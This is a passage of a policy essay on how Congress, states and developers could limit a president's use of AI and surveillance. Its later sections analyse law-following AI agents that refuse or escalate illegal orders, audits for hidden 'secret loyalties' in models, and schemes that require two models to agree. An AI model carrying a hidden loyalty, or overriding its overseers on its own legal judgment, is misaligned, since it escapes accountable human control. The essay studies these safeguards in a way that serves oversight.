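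That willingness disappeared when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. On June 5 a procedural vote failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198. Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted no and only seven Democrats voted yes. The law expired the next day.

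Several of the Republicans in this coalition demanded a warrant requirement, while Democrats mostly objected to Pulte, according to The Denver Gazette. Democratic leaders also called for significant reforms, and some Democrats had already made an argument that did not depend on Trump. In April, Jamie Raskin of Maryland told the House that the three-year bill was a "permission slip" for "the Trump administration and the next administration", NOTUS reported. But he went on to attack Kash Patel, Trump's FBI director.

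Events after the midterms suggest that some senior Democrats cared more about Pulte than about the law. Pulte held the post only briefly, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by November Himes and Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, wanted to renew the law before the new Democratic majorities took office. Trump would still be the president using it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes warning that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Himes may sincerely believe the country needs the program, but his position is hard to reconcile with the idea that Democrats would never trust Trump with it. Ron Wyden, who also opposed these powers under Obama, still refuses to renew them without major reforms and told Sledge that he has never felt so close to winning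 them.

The lapse shows that an opposition party and a few dissenters can stop a president from keeping a power that is about to expire. Passing a new limit is harder because the president can veto it and the president's allies may control which amendments come to a vote.

### Would voters punish their own side?

Legislators might defend limits more consistently if they expected voters to punish them for not doing so. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters would punish undemocratic candidates. They asked a national sample of Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates. Each candidate had a party and a set of policies, and some also held an undemocratic position. For example, some said a governor of their own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or should rule by executive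 order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate.

Undemocratic candidates lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share on average. In pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates of different parties also have different policies, the loss fell to 3.5 percent. Only about 13 percent of people were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting for the other party. Democrats and Republicans showed this double standard about equally.

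A loss of 3.5 percent could decide a close race, but a candidate who expected to win 60 percent of the vote could lose that much and still win easily. Voters also cannot directly punish a second-term president, so they would have to punish the president's party instead.

Graham and Svolik looked for the same behavior in a real election. On the night before Montana's special House election in May 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate and eventual winner, physically attacked a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the attack. Voters in politically moderate precincts turned against him, but the researchers found little sign of this in strongly Republican ones.

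The main objection to the experiment is that choosing between invented candidates is quick and artificial. People may also fail to recognize an undemocratic position. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan found that people tend to see a politician's undemocratic behavior as democratic when they like the politician's policies. This changes the explanation for why voters tolerate abuse, but a president is just as safe when supporters sincerely see no abuse as when they excuse it.

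Derek Holliday, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024). They analyzed surveys of more than 45,000 Americans and found that large majorities of both parties opposed violations of democratic norms. They place most of the blame on politicians rather than voters. Their finding is compatible with Graham and Svolik's, because people can sincerely oppose an abuse and still care more about taxes or abortion when they vote.

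Alia Braley and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023). They found that Americans were more willing to break democratic norms if they thought the other party would do so. When the researchers told people that their opponents valued these norms more than they had assumed, people became more committed to the norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. It is unclear how long this effect would last in a real campaign, when each side has a strong incentive to say the opposite.

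### Do Americans dislike presidents acting alone?

Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski think the public restrains presidents more than this research suggests. For *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), they ran three national survey experiments in which a president achieved the same policy either through Congress or alone. People judged the president more harshly for acting alone, and the penalty was greatest among those who supported the policy. In their book *No Blank Check* (2022), they argue that Americans have a general dislike of unchecked presidential power that goes beyond their opinion of the current president.

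Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017). In five survey experiments, they found that people judged unilateral action mainly by whether they liked the president and the policy, and did not reject it as a threat to checks and balances.

The disagreement is partly about what the experiments compare. If people can have the same policy with or without Congress, many prefer to involve Congress. But presidents usually act alone because Congress has refused or cannot agree, so their supporters must choose between the policy and nothing. Christenson and Kriner's result is probably a better guide to what supporters will accept in that situation. Presidents' use of AI may face even less resistance than executive orders, which are signed publicly, because people are unlikely to notice that software has changed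 how an agency chooses whom to investigate.

### Which agreements might last?

Both Republicans and Democrats have supported restrictions on bought data under Biden and Trump. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 to require a court order for such purchases, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor, although the Biden administration opposed the bill. In March 2026, Data for Progress asked voters what Congress should do about the wider surveillance law. Forty-one percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats wanted to renew it only with restrictions on bought data, while 26 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats did not want to renew it at all. Only 17 percent of Republicans wanted to renew it unchanged, even though Trump was about to demand that. Data for Progress described the law in its question as a way to conduct surveillance "without a warrant", which may have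 lowered support for it, but the gap between Republican voters and their representatives is too large for wording alone to explain.

Transparency is also popular in both parties. In YouGov's June 2026 survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans supported requiring the government to disclose when and how it uses AI to make decisions. The sample included so few people from each party that a gap of several points could be chance, but the parties are clearly close. However, transparency is easy to support in general, and YouGov did not ask whether people would still want it if it slowed deportations or a program they liked.

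Agreement about who can be trusted to use AI is much less durable. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI reversed within two years, and party majorities on Section 702 changed with the presidency. A Democratic victory in 2028 would probably make many Republicans suspicious of federal surveillance again and reassure many Democrats. A lasting limit would therefore need support from people who trust the current president. Rules about warrants, data purchases and disclosure are the most likely to get that support because they don't require anyone to change their mind about him.

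## Which limits have been proposed, and would they work?

Congress could write rules on warrants, data purchases and disclosure into law. The nearest opportunity in December 2026 is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, which often carries other measures. Other proposals would create auditors, make emergency powers expire, train AI agents to obey the law, or spread the government's work among several suppliers. Any of these limits could fail because a president can veto it, interpret it narrowly or classify the evidence of a breach.

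### The defense bill

The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 contains the more detailed rules on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require weapons to let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how it chose targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law. The review now rests on a directive that the executive branch can change by itself, and in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that the Senate text would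 effectively override any change that removed human involvement.

Most of this language came from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. It also borrows from a bill by Mark Kelly, another Democrat. The House version is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

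The Senate's requirements leave the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The directive's main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had a clear definition. Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, applies its design rules only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon can also waive its review for an urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not address those waivers. Last year's defense act does require the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

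These rules would do more to prevent accidents in war than abuse by a president. They make a human commander responsible, but robots that a president used against protesters would have a human commander too. Kelly's bill would protect operators who report that a weapon is unreliable or hard to control, but it does not mention operators who report that an order is illegal. It would also forbid the Pentagon to field the most autonomous weapons until its testing director had certified them, but the administration has proposed cutting that director's budget by two-thirds.

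The Arms Control Association says the Senate bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. Even a strict rule for the Pentagon would not cover the FBI or ICE. The same bill would also have the Pentagon deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed", in the words of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The votes on the bill are a poor measure of lawmakers' views on AI because the war with Iran dominated them. The House committee approved its version 44–12, MeriTalk reported, but the full House passed it by only 216–212. Democrats overwhelmingly voted no and cited the war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The Senate committee voted 18–9 for its version, with Kelly opposed even though it contained his own provision. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in July, also because of the war (CBS News, *Senate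 Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

In a separate amendment, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply high-risk technology, as the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. The amendment failed 16–25 along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Republicans accepted general rules on autonomous weapons from Democrats but rejected this amendment, which would have rebuked their own president.

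On December 3, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step toward combining the defense bill with money to keep the government open after December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that negotiators had not yet released a text, so the AI provisions could still change or disappear. The White House also wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Basumallik and colleagues pointed out in July that the defense bill could be used for another attempt. Congress dropped preemption from last year's defense bill shortly before passing it.

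### Who would check the checkers?

Someone has to check whether officials obey a statute. One proposal is an inspector general for AI, who could examine any agency's models, instructions and logs. Inspectors general already investigate waste and abuse inside departments, so the idea is familiar and would be fairly cheap to carry out.

The weakness of an AI inspector general is that presidents can fire inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In 2009, Barack Obama removed an inspector general, saying only that he no longer had full confidence in him. Congress could try to give an AI inspector general stronger protection, but after *Slaughter* the courts would probably strike that protection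 down.

An auditor who works for Congress would be safer. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But the GAO can have trouble getting records. In 2002 a judge threw out its lawsuit for documents about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Congress could get around this by barring agencies from spending money on any AI system whose logs GAO staff with security clearances cannot read. Officials who spent the money anyway would break a law that carries criminal penalties.

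Oversight also fails when Congress orders it but provides no resources for it. Last year's defense act required the creation of a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. The committee was due by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign by the end of June that it existed.

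The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people use it each year. That threshold makes sense for office software, but it would exclude the most worrying kind of system in this debate, one that lets ten people do the work of thousands.

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year until a Republican majority closed it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over part of its work. A team of 200 AI specialists with security clearances, at $300,000 each, would cost $60 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of the $1.15 trillion defense budget. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because AI companies pay much more. Courts need less help because judges can already appoint their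 own experts, and since 2015 the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside advisers, including technical ones.

### Emergencies that end by themselves

Because a president can veto Congress's attempts to end an emergency, 34 senators are enough to keep one going. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which the Utah Republican Mike Lee introduced in 2019 after Trump's border wall emergency, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. Members of both parties have supported versions of the idea.

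Expiry dates on presidential powers would be a much stronger limit, because the president would need majorities in both chambers to renew a power and could not use a veto to keep it. The lapse of Section 702, a surveillance law, in June 2026 is good evidence that expiry dates work.

Legislators might approve every renewal, especially after an attack. With nearly 50 emergencies in force, two hours of debate on each would take almost 100 hours a year in each chamber, and leaders would be tempted to renew them all in one vote. Lee's bill avoided most of this work by exempting emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the sanctions law. But a president would probably use that law to freeze accounts and block payments after a cyberattack. A better version would exempt sanctions on foreigners and let any measure that affects Americans' payments or messages expire unless Congress renewed it.

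Software can also gather a lot of information in thirty days. An expiry date can stop monitoring from becoming permanent, but officials could still use the data from the first month unless the law also required them to delete it.

### A person who approves everything

Many proposals require a human to approve what an AI system recommends. This keeps an official in the process who might refuse, and gives a court someone to hold responsible. But the reviews tend to become less careful over time. If the system is usually right, checking it feels like wasted effort, and managers start to count how many cases each person clears.

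This has already happened at private companies. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, formally making every decision themselves but spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In war, a hurried check can kill people. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the military's targeting system, had relied on old information about the school, which had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote him blaming people who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Someone who approves a target on the same screen that shows the outdated record is unlikely to notice the error.

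Proper checking takes a lot of labor. Suppose software recommends canceling 10,000 people's benefits and is wrong about 500 of them. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each case and catch 80 percent of the errors, the work takes about 1,670 hours and 100 people wrongly lose benefits. If they spend 30 seconds and catch 10 percent, the work takes 83 hours and 450 people wrongly lose benefits. These catch rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own by secretly adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers found. Congress could require agencies to publish that figure, which would be far more informative than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

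Even careful reviewers would mostly catch mistakes rather than deliberate abuse, because a president could give the job of reviewing to people who supported the abuse. Human approval protects against that only if the reviewers are career staff whom the president cannot easily replace, and the courts are now deciding how much protection those staff have.

### AI that obeys the law

If AI agents replace officials, they could also take over the officials' duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that developers should build agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for order otherwise. The law would treat the agents as having duties, without giving them rights. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law, and argues that the government above all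 should not be allowed to use them.

A law-following AI agent differs most visibly from a loyal one when the law is clear. Suppose the White House tells an AI agent at the IRS to audit five of the president's critics. A loyal agent would start the audits, but a law-following agent would refuse, because since 1998 it has been a crime for the president or White House staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. If the president then ordered a harsh but lawful change in audit policy for everyone, the law-following agent would carry it out. It would have no political program of its own, which answers much of the complaint that civil servants obstruct policies they dislike.

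To judge whether an order is legal, an AI agent would have to work out what the order would do in practice, find the relevant statutes and rulings, and estimate how a court would decide. It could carry out orders that were probably lawful and refuse those that were plainly illegal, but it would need to ask somebody about the cases in between.

AI agents would need to ask for legal review quite often. Suppose they receive a million orders a year nationwide, of which 1,000 are illegal. If they recognize 95 percent of the illegal orders and wrongly object to 1 percent of the lawful ones, they will object to about 10,900 orders, more than nine in ten of them lawful. Refusing all of these would seriously disrupt ordinary government. If the agents instead referred them to lawyers who spent two hours on each, 11 full-time lawyers could review them all. That is a small staff, but the review would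 work only if the right lawyers did it.

This is the hardest problem with the proposal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose head the president appoints, issues legal opinions that other executive branch officials normally treat as binding. In 2002 the office advised that interrogators could lawfully use methods that most people would call torture. Goldsmith withdrew that opinion two years later, when he ran the office. In 2010, under Obama, the office concluded that the government could kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, without a trial. An agent that always deferred to the office would have accepted both opinions. It would follow the law as the president's lawyers interpreted it, which in the worst case is close to obeying the president.

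An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law would create a different problem, because the company that trained it would be deciding what the law means for an elected government. The agent also couldn't ask a judge, because federal courts decide actual disputes and don't give advice.

A reasonable compromise is to rank statutes and court rulings first and let the office's opinions settle only the questions they leave open. When an AI agent thought an opinion contradicted a court ruling, it would pause and send the question to someone outside the president's control, such as the GAO's lawyers or cleared congressional committee staff. In a real emergency, a named official could overrule the agent and take personal responsibility in writing. Presidents would object that this lets Congress's staff interfere with executive power, and the present Supreme Court might agree. The version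 most likely to survive would have the agent report the disagreement to Congress and then obey, unless the order is flagrantly illegal.

The agent also has to judge whether an order is lawful, which is a separate question from whether the president could be prosecuted for giving it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, but that immunity does not make an order lawful for those who carry it out. An agent trained to avoid acts that could lead to a conviction might miss the distinction.

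Finally, a law-following agent would prevent only the abuses that the law forbids. It would let officials buy location data on millions of Americans, because no statute forbids it, and it would help send troops under the Insurrection Act if the president declared that the Act's conditions were met.

### What the developers promise

Some AI companies have written rules that go further than the law. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to help with illegitimate seizures of power. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider the process used (an election or fraud, for example), whether courts, voters and the press can still hold the person accountable, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. The constitution notes that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, so an act can be legal and still fail this test.

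OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses the subject by naming particular harms. The 2025 version prohibits using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. Models must obey applicable laws but should not enforce law or morality, for example by reporting their users, so they would be as unlikely as Claude to expose an abuse.

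It is doubtful that these rules bind military versions. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. OpenAI states that its basic prohibitions apply to all its deployments, and when it announced its Pentagon agreement, it said the agreement reflected its ban on domestic mass surveillance. But outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network. A company can also rewrite its rules at any time, and the Pentagon has shown that it will punish a supplier for keeping rules it dislikes.

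Nobody elected these companies, and that is a strong objection to a test of legitimacy that goes beyond the law. Congress could answer it by writing a narrower rule for everyone who sells AI to the government. An agency could buy a model only if the model refused a set of flagrantly illegal orders, such as closing Congress or arresting judges. Legislators would then set the limits, and the president could not reward the most obedient supplier. Secret test questions would cost little to write, but they would have to include small tasks that hide a larger purpose, which models now handle worst.

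### Several suppliers

Trump has ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of advanced models from multiple vendors, and both versions of the defense bill would encourage competition. His administration wants protection against suppliers. Tech Policy Press describes fears that contractors could shut off systems the military depends on, and notes that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army.

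Competition among AI suppliers makes abuse easier, rather than restraining it, when a president can choose among them. Suppose five companies' models would each refuse an improper order 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one complies is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5), compared with 20 percent for a single supplier.

The result reverses if two models from different companies must both agree. If their mistakes were independent, a given pair would comply only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Models that learned from similar data will make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. Officials must also be unable to try pair after pair until one accepts. The rule would also help against a secret loyalty that only one company's model had. It would roughly double the cost of computing and slow some decisions. The added cost and delay are acceptable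 for canceling visas or choosing whom to investigate, but probably not for missile defense.

Auditors looking for secret loyalties would need access to a model's weights and training data. Developers will rightly worry about theft, since every additional person with access adds to the risk. Auditors could reduce that risk by working inside the developer's own secure facilities. Some auditors should answer to Congress rather than the president.

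Some oversight of this kind already exists to build on. Last year's defense act calls for common testing standards and requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and lawfulness of its AI, according to Lawfare, though the agencies do this tracking themselves.

### What the states can do

States cannot regulate federal agencies, but they can refuse to help them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about background checks for gun buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program. A state can therefore refuse to search its databases for the president. Conservative sheriffs brought that case, and liberal cities have since relied on the same principle to stay out of immigration enforcement.

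A state can also decline to keep the data. New Hampshire makes police delete most license plate scans within three minutes. No agency can demand or buy a deleted record, and deleting it costs the federal government nothing. But police lose old scans that sometimes help solve crimes. As a compromise, a state could keep scans for three days instead of a year and hold less than 1 percent as much data.

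Federal money remains the president's main way to pressure a reluctant state, as Colorado's retreat suggests. States can also abuse surveillance, and they cannot control what private apps sell about their residents unless they restrict data brokers. Still, fifty state governments run by different parties are harder to capture than one federal government, and a governor can refuse without the White House's permission.

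### When the president is the obstacle

A president would probably veto a serious limit, but Congress can sometimes override a veto. It overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defense bill within days, the only override of his first term. Republicans who would not have fought him over one clause were unwilling to lose the whole bill.

Presidents more often get around a limit by interpreting it. When Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005, George W. Bush signed the law but said he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners in exchange for an American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The GAO found this illegal, but the prisoners were already gone. A duty to notify Congress, like the one for weapons waivers, is easy to break when the action cannot be reversed.

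The government can keep its interpretation of a law secret for years. After 2001, Congress let the government collect business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Under Bush and Obama, officials persuaded the secret surveillance court that this law covered nearly every American's phone records. The public learned of the collection from Edward Snowden in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not allow it.

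Some proposals resist these methods better than others. The table gives a rough judgment of each proposal, assuming Congress or a state has already adopted it.

| Proposal | Dependence on the president's goodwill | Cost in government capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers that expire | Low, because doing nothing ends them | Floor time in Congress, and some risk of a gap in a real crisis |
| States that delete or withhold data | Low | Some lost evidence for police |
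| No money for AI systems that auditors cannot inspect | Fairly low, if Congress defends its budget | Cleared specialists and slower purchases |
| Two models that must agree | Medium, because agencies run the systems | About twice the computing, and slower decisions |
| Law-following AI | Medium to high, depending on who answers its legal questions | Lawyers and testing, plus lawful work that it delays |
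| Human approval | High if the president can replace the reviewers | A great deal of staff time |
| Inspector general for AI | High | Small |
| Developers' own rules | High, because the president can change suppliers | Almost none |

The safest proposals for Congress are those that require the president to get its active consent. Spending requires that consent, and one chamber can insist on a condition by refusing to pass a budget without it, which takes fewer votes than overriding a veto. Democrats take over the House on January 3, 2027, and could make such a demand of Trump, as a Republican House could of a Democratic president. The other side can respond by letting the government shut down, and presidents have found ways around a refusal. When Congress would not pay for all of Trump's border wall in 2019, he declared an emergency and used military construction money. A spending limit on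 AI would need a clause that forbids the president to replace the missing money from another account, and it would work better if emergency powers had already begun to expire.
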